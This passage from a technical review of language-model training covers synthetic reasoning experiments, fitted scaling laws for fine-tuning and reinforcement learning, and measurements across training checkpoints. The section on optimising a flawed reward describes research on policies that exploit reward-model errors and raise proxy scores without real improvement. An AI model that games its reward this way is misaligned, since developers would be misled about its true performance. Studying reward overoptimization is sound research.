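Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning as uses of the same compute, counting operations to convert between them. In reinforcement learning, generating an answer, scoring it with a reference model and updating the weights together take about 5/3 as much compute per token as ordinary training. With six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, 100 reinforcement learning steps of 1,024 problems each use as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

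Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On those problems, spending 20% of the compute on reinforcement learning and the rest on mid-training gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending 80% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. The paper's summary says that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beats reinforcement learning alone on the harder problems by 10.8%. However, its appendix reports that reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 once the budget reached 8.4 billion tokens. The main comparison also appears uneven, since the text describes 1 billion tokens of mid-training and 100 steps of reinforcement learning as equivalent, but by the paper's conversion the 100 steps use twice as much compute.

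The last experiment changed the reward. A model that receives a reward only for the final answer can reach the right number through wrong steps. Because the generator knows the correct graph, the researchers could reward the steps too:

reward = 0.2 × (final answer correct) + 0.8 × (share of steps correct)

If the final answer is right but only three of five steps are, the reward is 0.68 instead of 1. Adding the steps to the reward raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5% and reduced structural errors in the reasoning. A stricter rule that gave no reward unless every step was right also worked well. Ordinary reasoning text has no answer key for the steps, so a developer would need another model to judge them, and that model would make its own mistakes.

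### From synthetic tasks to ordinary language

A controlled experiment shows what caused its own result, but the same cause may not dominate in a language model trained on web text, where many other things vary. Researchers can check this only by repeating the experiment on ordinary language, and few of the papers reporting these findings did so.

As a check, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with about 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then put each checkpoint through the same SFT and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the slope grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

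This is good evidence that the form of the law is not specific to chess. However, the check used only one model size and one pretraining run, so it could not measure the effect of size. It also did not test the best division of compute or the different effects on easy and hard problems.

The largest test of synthetic predictions concerns architecture. Allen-Zhu found that models with under 100 million weights reasoned two to four times as deeply on his synthetic tasks when he added what he calls Canon layers. These add to each token's representation a weighted sum of its own values and those of the three tokens before it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. In each of the four combinations of size and data, the worst Transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks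 than the best one without them. At the best learning rates, the gain was between 0.8 and 1.5 points.

A second prediction also held. With Canon layers, the simplest of three lower-compute alternatives to ordinary attention matched or beat the other two.

At 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, most of these differences were indistinguishable from noise, so a failed replication at that scale would have been weak evidence against the synthetic result. But this makes the method harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that a real training run was too small to show the effect. The runs on 1 to 2 trillion tokens resolve that concern in this case, though the same researcher made the predictions and tested them.

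The ranking of designs transferred from the synthetic setting to web text, but the abilities did not appear on the same schedule. Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing gives 33%, and no model was reliably better than that after 1 trillion tokens of web text. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50% on the shortest version and lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text. In the synthetic setting, models a hundredth of the size learn chains with more steps because their data contain many examples of such chains.

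Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining, because a model can be hard to teach after pretraining. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result on exposure. However, his large runs do not test this recommendation, since he evaluated all the models before any post-training.

The table lists the main findings and whether the same researchers repeated them on models trained on ordinary language:

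| Finding | Synthetic evidence | Repeated on ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after reinforcement learning | Chess, four sizes | Yes, one mathematics model |
| More pretraining tokens speed up reinforcement learning | Chess, four sizes | Yes, the same model |
| Larger budgets favour a larger share of reinforcement learning | Chess | No |
| Reinforcement learning acts differently on easy and hard problems | Chess moves | No |
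| Pass@128 rises only on problems just beyond pretraining | Word problems | No |
| A little pretraining exposure lets a skill transfer | Word problems | No |
| Harder test problems favour more reinforcement learning over mid-training | Word problems | No |
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Five synthetic tasks | Yes, up to 8 billion weights, before post-training |

A "no" here means only that the original work did not include the test. Some of these findings are consistent with results from ordinary models, such as the drops in pass@k that Yue and colleagues reported. But they could not vary what pretraining covered, so their results do not confirm the cause.

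### What the designs leave out

Each pipeline trains on one kind of task, so there is little conflict between its stages. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to school problems, performance on zoo problems stayed the same. This is weak evidence that training on one task preserves performance on others, because both settings use the same arithmetic. A pipeline with one task cannot reproduce conflicts such as Qwen's weaker refusals after mathematics training or Olmo 3's loss of chat quality. Neither study includes preference optimization. Song and colleagues' puzzle experiment partly addresses the single-task limitation, since it mixed generated puzzles into ordinary text and could measure the effect on both.

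Both studies use exact rewards, since chess puzzles have one designated solution and the word problems come with an answer key. In practice, developers often use a learned reward model, which makes systematic mistakes that a policy can exploit. Synthetic data would suit the study of this problem because researchers would know the right answers. They could train a reward model on deliberately flawed labels, vary the flaw, and measure exactly when the policy starts to exploit it.

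The models also use no tools. Chess puzzles involve several turns, but the opponent's replies come from a fixed solution and the first wrong move ends the episode. An agent that searches files or runs code can recover from a mistake, and what it sees next is not fixed in advance.

Scale is the remaining gap. The word-problem models have 100 million weights, and the largest chess model in the fitted law has 680 million, compared with 32 billion for Olmo 3 Think. Shen and colleagues' prediction error more than doubled when they extrapolated from 200 million weights to 680 million, a factor of only 3.4. They say their exponents describe the structure of the link between pretraining and reinforcement learning and should not be used as quantitative predictions for language models.

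## Fitted scaling laws for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A phenomenological law, such as the joint law for chess, is a formula that fits measurements and predicts new ones, although nobody has derived its constants from a mechanism. Developers have used such laws to plan pretraining for years, but comparable laws for reinforcement learning on language models are recent and based on far fewer training runs.

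### Pretraining loss and the learning-rate schedule

The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built with its help. For N weights and D training tokens, the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Because the exponents α and β are similar, the best way to use more compute is to increase weights and tokens in roughly equal proportion.

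The form of the law has held up better than its constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure, refitted the formula and got a β of about 0.37. With that value, doubling the training data would remove 22% of the third term instead of 18%.

The Chinchilla law predicts the loss at the end of a run whose learning rate has finished falling, but not the loss along the way. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the whole curve:

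L(s) = L₀ + A S₁^(−α) − C S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates used up to step s. S₂ measures how far the learning rate has fallen, and the effect of each drop builds up over the following steps. A high learning rate raises S₁ quickly, which lowers the loss, and a late decay lowers it further by raising S₂. After fitting the constants to one or two runs, a developer can predict the loss curve for an untried schedule. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) refined the second term and searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. That schedule beat the common cosine schedule in real runs.

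These formulas assume that the data stay the same, but in Olmo 3's mid-training the data changed while the learning rate fell. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for the shift between the old and new data. Its law is one of the few fitted laws that span two training stages, though both stages train on next-token prediction.

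### Fine-tuning data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured what pretraining is worth in units of fine-tuning data. They asked how much extra data a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. For models pretrained on English text and fine-tuned on Python code, this amount grew as

D_T ∝ D_F^0.18 N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N the number of weights. Making the model ten times as large multiplies the value of pretraining by about 2.4, and using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies it by about 1.5. The law holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce. With plenty of data, pretraining sometimes made small models worse than training from scratch.

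Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied models with 1 to 16 billion weights in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* and fitted

L = A / (X^α D_F^β) + E

where X is the model size or the amount of pretraining data. The two factors multiply here, while in the Chinchilla law the two terms add. A larger model thus removes the same fraction of the reducible loss whatever the size of the fine-tuning set. Model size helped more than extra pretraining data, but the exponents varied with the task, so a developer has to fit them again for each one.

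A pure power law also fails for small datasets. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that the loss first falls slowly and only later follows a power law. Their formula adds a constant for what the model already learned in pretraining:

L = B / (D₀ + D_F^β) + E

Suppose D₀ = 100 and β = 0.5. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples cuts the reducible loss by 45%, and going from 10,000 to 1 million cuts what remains by 82%. A straight line fitted to the first few points on a log-log plot would badly underestimate the second gain.

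All of these laws predict the loss on text similar to the fine-tuning data. When the Olmo team fine-tuned on its preferred responses, the benchmark average fell by almost six points. A law for the loss on those responses would probably not have predicted this drop.

### Optimising a flawed reward

The first widely used law for a later stage of training described how it goes wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. Progress depended on the distance d = √KL(π‖π₀) from the starting policy π₀. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, respectively, the change in gold score followed

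R = d(α − βd) and R = d(α − β ln d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula peaks at R = 1 when d is 2, and returns to zero when d is 4. A distance of 2 corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 148 samples per prompt. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so the decline can't be detected from the proxy alone. Larger proxies delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, which suggests that it acted much like stopping early.

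Preference optimization has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for DPO and related methods, even though these have no separate reward model. In some runs, performance began to decline before the end of the first pass through the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautiously combining several reward models nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n and reduced it for reinforcement learning.

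However, the distance d cannot be the whole explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence with no real improvement. The reward models tested in the paper did not seem to make such errors. The fitted curves therefore describe a typical sort of reward error. Estimating α and β also requires a gold score, which developers lack in practice.

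### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

With an answer key in place of a learned reward, the measured score should level off without turning down. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether early training predicts where. They fitted the average pass rate R after an amount of compute C with a sigmoid:

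R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6, the midpoint is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The score is then 0.40 at 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 at 3,000 and 0.56 at 9,000. Doubling the compute to 18,000 GPU-hours adds less than 0.02.

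Most runs started with a model of 8 billion weights that had already gone through SFT on reasoning traces, and trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems. It excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most fits because the reward rises almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the problems, and some recipes behave erratically then.

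Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000 GPU-hour run.

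The forecast is impressive as a sign of stability, but it was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and exponent of 1.70, the 8-billion-parameter model would have made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even from a starting score of zero, its score would rise by only about three percentage points between the two, so a forecast of no change would have missed by no more than that.

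The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also tried the power law R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. Its ceiling was 1.0 when they fitted it between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when they started the fit at 5,000. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 for both ranges.

### What moved the ceiling

ScaleRL generates answers and updates the weights on separate sets of processors that run different code. Both sets compute a probability for every token, and the update depends on the ratio of these probabilities. Small rounding differences push this ratio away from 1 even when the weights are identical. When Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer with 32-bit numbers on both sets of processors, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

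That gap is nearly as large as the one between the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling of 0.61 under the standard recipe and Scout's 0.71. No solvable model of reinforcement learning discussed so far includes rounding errors, so none could have predicted the gap. The lower figure of 0.52 is somewhat uncertain, because the baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the figure had to be extrapolated from that short run.

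The effect also depended on the rest of the recipe. In a second set of experiments, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete recipe and undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Removing the precision fix from the 8-billion-parameter model made little difference to the ceiling. Nearly all the variants ended within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs, and differed mainly in how fast they got there. The precision fix still helped on Scout.

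Some changes did raise the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 prompts | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches slow learning at first but raise scores later. If the standard and large-batch runs both started at a score of 0.3, these constants would put the standard run 13 points ahead at 10,000 GPU-hours and about one point behind at 50,000. A developer who compared the two settings in a short experiment would choose the wrong one, unless the fit to the early data showed the large-batch run's higher ceiling.

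### Two ceilings that fit the same short run

Often it cannot. The following table compares the worked example, which has a ceiling of 0.6, with a second curve that starts from the same score but has a ceiling of 0.8, a midpoint of 2,260 and an exponent of 0.85:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.6 | Ceiling 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.330 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3,000 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
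| 9,000 | 0.560 | 0.658 |

Up to 1,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by at most 0.003, far less than the noise in a typical evaluation, but by 9,000 GPU-hours they are ten points apart. Short runs therefore can't show which curve is right, which is the reason *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives for fitting a straight line in log C to the chess runs. Only the smallest chess model trained for long enough to determine the sigmoid.

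Checking that a fit is stable does not fully show that it is right, because a wrong formula can also give stable estimates. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same sigmoid to a system that generates its own training problems, and its fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when half of the data points were left out at random. The paper notes that nobody can observe the true ceiling, and uses the fit only to supplement long runs.

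### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their test loss L is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and it follows

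log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

If k is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute C multiplies the error rate by 0.79, so an error rate of 50% falls to 40% and then to 32%. Larger models learn more efficiently, but with diminishing returns. If N₀ is 10 billion, k reaches 76% of its maximum at 32 billion weights and 88% at 72 billion. One result is that, early on, the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one with the same compute, because a smaller model gets more training steps from it.

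Tan and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion weights and correctly predicted the slope for the 72-billion model, which is 2.25 times as large as the largest model they fitted. The same formula, with different constants, also fitted the Llama 3 family well, though the largest Llama model reached an accuracy of about 50%, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

The law has no ceiling below 100%, because the predicted error rate falls towards zero as compute grows. It is the same as the power law that Khatri and colleagues tried, with A set to 1, the value their fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave. Their run then levelled off near 0.65. Tan and colleagues describe the period of rapid improvement, when a power law and a sigmoid can look alike, so the good fit does not show that improvement would continue. Cheng and colleagues, who derived such curves from strategy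 selection, explain why several formulas can fit a limited range.

Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating data. With the total number of training examples fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. Moderate reuse may therefore help developers who have few training problems.

### Entropy as a predictor of reward

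A law can use the state of the policy as its input instead of the compute spent. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) related the reward R to the policy's entropy H:

R = b − a e^H

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, the reward is 0.16 when H is 1, 0.37 when H is 0.5 and 0.50 when H is zero. On this account, the policy gains reward by becoming less varied in its outputs, and the ceiling b − a can be predicted from early training. The relationship applies to runs with no measures to maintain entropy. Cui and colleagues propose such measures because a policy with no entropy cannot explore further.

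Khatri and colleagues doubt that entropy is a reliable guide to performance. Two of their runs with different batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the run with larger batches did much better on benchmarks throughout. The formula could still hold if a and b differed between the runs, but the constants would then depend on the recipe, so a developer could not fit them once for a base model and then predict reward from entropy.

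### How to divide reinforcement learning compute

Fitted laws can be used to forecast a score or to choose how to allocate a compute budget. In reinforcement learning, the number of sampled answers equals the number of problems in each batch times the number of answers per problem times the number of updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best combination of these three settings for different budgets.

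The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget, then leveled off. The limit was about 512 answers on problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time. It was lower on problems that the model solved at most 6% of the time, because with very many answers per problem, most samples go to problems that still yield no success. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the limit fell to 256, and sampling more answers per problem led to overfitting.

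If each problem had its own logits, more updates would in theory be better than more answers per update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the departure from this prediction to interference, in which an update for one problem damages performance on another. Some problems that the model could solve at the start ended with success rates near zero, and larger groups of answers spread progress more evenly across problems. A kernel between prompts describes this kind of effect, but the fitted rule does not include one.

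Other studies found that group size matters less. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from varying the group size between 8 and 32 answers per problem while keeping the total batch fixed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, groups of 5 and 64 reached similar final scores on school mathematics, and the smaller groups used less compute early on. These studies used narrower ranges, other starting models and other problems, all of which shift the best setting in the *IsoCompute Playbook*.

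Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute budget among generating answers, updating the weights and computing rewards. In their tests on a model with 3 billion weights, the best share for updates was about 72% when rewards came from simple rules. It fell to about 44% when another model scored the reasoning steps, partly because the scoring model used some of the budget.

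The best share also depended on the measure of success. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was in most cases highest at the setting with the most updates, while scores from a separate model that judged the quality of the reasoning were highest at a middle setting. The differences are small. The best accuracies under two of the reward systems, 0.714 and 0.708, differ by three questions out of 500. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim a general law, and their method for picking a split from small pilot runs did not improve results on held-out runs.

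### From validation problems to benchmarks

The most accurate forecasts are of performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Testing on such problems is sensible for comparing recipes, but a developer usually wants to know how the model will perform on other tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while the validation score was still rising, so a correct forecast of the validation curve would not have predicted the plateau in benchmark scores.

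The connection is even weaker outside mathematics. Tan and colleagues found steady improvement on both easy and hard mathematics benchmarks, but only marginal gains in programming and science, and lower scores on logic puzzles for the larger models.

A recipe that scales well from one starting model may do little for another. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) applied the main parts of ScaleRL to a model with 0.5 billion weights. Accuracy rose from 2.3% to 4.0% on AMC competition problems but fell from 0.51% to 0.29% on harder olympiad problems. This shows that constants fitted to a model with 8 billion weights are of little use for predicting results from a starting model that rarely succeeds. It does not contradict the larger runs, because the model was weak and the set of problems was narrow.

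Some of the difficulty in extrapolating may come from the scores themselves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in two video-game environments. The average reward per episode extrapolated poorly, because rewards in a game do not track learning evenly. The study then computed Elo ratings, as used in chess, counting a win for whichever agent got the higher reward in the same test episode. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and this trend held for budgets up to 100 times larger. In one game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent beats the weaker one in 78% of episodes.

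This kind of rating predicts who will win, but not which abilities the winner has. Even with the better measure, the best model size in that game did not always increase with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue that some environments may not have scaling laws.

Abilities that have not yet appeared are the hardest to predict. If every small model scores at chance, a sigmoid fitted to their scores gives almost no information about when scores will begin to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints of varying strength to benchmark questions and fits a single law to pretraining compute and hint strength. The law stays flat until an emergence point and then follows a sigmoid. Hints can reveal progress on questions with known solutions, but developers still have to choose the questions beforehand.

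## Measurements on open models across training stages

A fitted law relates compute or model size to a score but doesn't describe what changes inside the model. Researchers can use saved checkpoints to measure those changes directly in ordinary language models, whose training data wasn't designed for an experiment.

### Which checkpoints are public

Few model families have public checkpoints from more than one training stage. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order, but its checkpoints cover only pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI released pretraining checkpoints for OLMo and OLMo 2, and checkpoints from every training stage for Olmo 3. Its Tülu 3.1 models have checkpoints from SFT, DPO and RLVR, but they start from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for which Meta published no intermediate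 pretraining checkpoints.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the weights of their most capable models, along with the data and settings of each training stage. DeepSeek published the weights of its base model V3 and of R1-Zero, which it trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, so outsiders can at least compare the model before and after that stage.

### How many dimensions the representations use

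Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how widely a model's features spread. They ran about 10,000 texts through each checkpoint and took the final layer's features at the last token of each text. They then split the variance of these features among perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

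exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

In both OLMo 2 and Pythia models, the loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, while the effective rank collapsed during learning-rate warmup, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. During the growth phase, Pythia's answers to trivia questions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in its training text. Most of the improvement in trivia accuracy came later, as the effective rank shrank.

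A toy model with linear features and a softmax output reproduces all three phases when some tokens are much more common than others and the features have fewer dimensions than there are tokens. If either condition is missing, the final contraction disappears. It also disappears when the usual loss is replaced with squared error, which Saxe and colleagues use in their solution for deep linear networks. Li and colleagues present the toy model as an explanation of a pattern they had already measured.

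In Tülu 3.1, the effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR. This reversal is relevant to the requirement that a theory cover changes of objective. Earlier work gave some reason to expect the rise during DPO, because it found that image models gain effective rank when they train on contrasts between matching and non-matching examples. The DPO loss has the same form, with one non-matching example. The toy model covers only pretraining, so it did not predict the fall during RLVR. That fall accompanied a drop in pass@256 on competition mathematics, but Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

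They also interpret the rise in effective rank during SFT as support for the lazy, nearly linear description of fine-tuning. This support seems weak, because a change in effective rank is a change in the features, which the lazy limit holds fixed.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published weights from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization, which they group together, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that changed were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and the change to each matrix had almost full rank. A change to few weights can have full rank, as in a matrix where every diagonal entry is non-zero and all other entries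 are zero.

The share of weights that training changes seems to depend more on the data than on the algorithm. SFT on correct answers the model had generated itself left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a reinforcement learning run hardly affected the share of unchanged weights (68.8% instead of 69.8%). This evidence bears on the role of policy-dependent data and counts against an explicit penalty as the reason the weights stay near their values from the previous stage.

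How many weights count as unchanged depends on how one counts. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values lie further apart as they get larger. Near 0.001 the stored values are about 0.000008 apart. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, so a small weight could move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. Their appendix also gives the results for a much stricter tolerance:

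| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO (preference optimization) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. On a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than SFT under this stricter count, but it did not always change only a small part of the network. The lowest reinforcement learning figures came from ProRL runs, which lasted thousands of steps.

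### Zero gradients or rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded from one run that about 72% of the weights had never been updated. Zhu and colleagues dispute this because most of the apparent sparsity of the updates vanished when they raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

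The most direct measurements come from Miahi and Belilovsky's *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics, using four random seeds. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, and each forward pass uses a copy rounded to bfloat16. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and most single updates between 0.0000001 and 0.000001.

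A rough calculation suggests that rounding alone can produce sparsity of roughly the observed size, even if no gradient is ever zero. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on a stored value has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different one. If each step moves the weight by 0.000003, the learning rate in these experiments, in a random direction, the typical distance after 400 steps is 20 times one step, or 0.00006. About 69% of such weights would still round to their original value after 400 steps, and about 29% would after 3,000. These percentages are not predictions for real training runs, because real updates are often smaller and are not independent. R1-Zero, for example, kept 86% of its weights (at the looser tolerance) after 8,000 steps.

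Miahi and Belilovsky's argument from weight sizes and the learning rate implies that 95% to 98% of weights stay unchanged at each step, close to the measured 99%. Anyone could have done this calculation before the first measurements, but it came afterwards, as an explanation of them. Because so few weights change, Miahi and Belilovsky and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) send only the changed values from the processors that update the weights to those that generate answers, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold.

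Sparsity is also a poor predictor of forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the sparsity, size and rank of the update as predictors of forgetting, and none predicted it consistently across their experiments.

### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the update look sparse, but argue that it cannot explain why different runs change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight checkpoint by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. Of the weights in one layer's query matrix that changed in at least one of two runs, an average of 58% changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

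Principal weights are the largest entries in an approximation of a pretrained matrix that keeps only the matrix's strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and changed small weights more often than chance. It also barely rotated the strongest directions of each matrix, while SFT rotated them much further. The same pattern appeared in models trained with DPO and in agents trained to search the web or fix software.

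Zhu and colleagues propose that each on-policy step changes the model's outputs only slightly, that the pretrained weights keep such steps away from directions in which the loss curves steeply, and that rounding hides the smallest changes. Some of the evidence also fits simpler explanations. Large weights need larger updates before their stored value changes, so rounding alone would make training appear to avoid the principal weights. The researchers also rotated or permuted the weights of two layers without changing what the network computes, and the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers. This shows that the location of the changes depends on the pretrained weights. But the overlap compares weights by position, and a permutation moves each weight to a different position, so many other explanations would also predict the drop. The researchers did not measure curvature directly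 because it would have required too much computation.

Zhu and colleagues' training experiments are harder to explain by rounding. When they trained only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores, the model progressed more slowly than under any other selection they tried. When they trained about 70% of the weights, favouring small and non-principal ones, the model closely followed ordinary training. An earlier report had suggested that PiSSA, a low-rank adapter that starts from the principal directions, should improve reinforcement learning further. Zhu and colleagues predicted from their account that it would not. In their tests on two models, PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary adapters, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed.

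This work is mainly relevant to the requirement that a theory take structured starting weights into account. Mukherjee and colleagues ended their paper by asking for a theory of the sparsity, and Zhu and colleagues offered their account in response, so only the follow-up experiments test it as a prediction.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

An effect of pretraining can also appear only after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B pretraining checkpoints, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, by up to 3% on a test of chat quality and about 2% on science questions. It performed similarly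 to a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues point out that this comparison is confounded because all the checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate when pretraining stopped. To remove the confound, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate worsened its predictions of web text. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect. With enough noise, the noised model's loss first fell and then rose as pretraining length increased.

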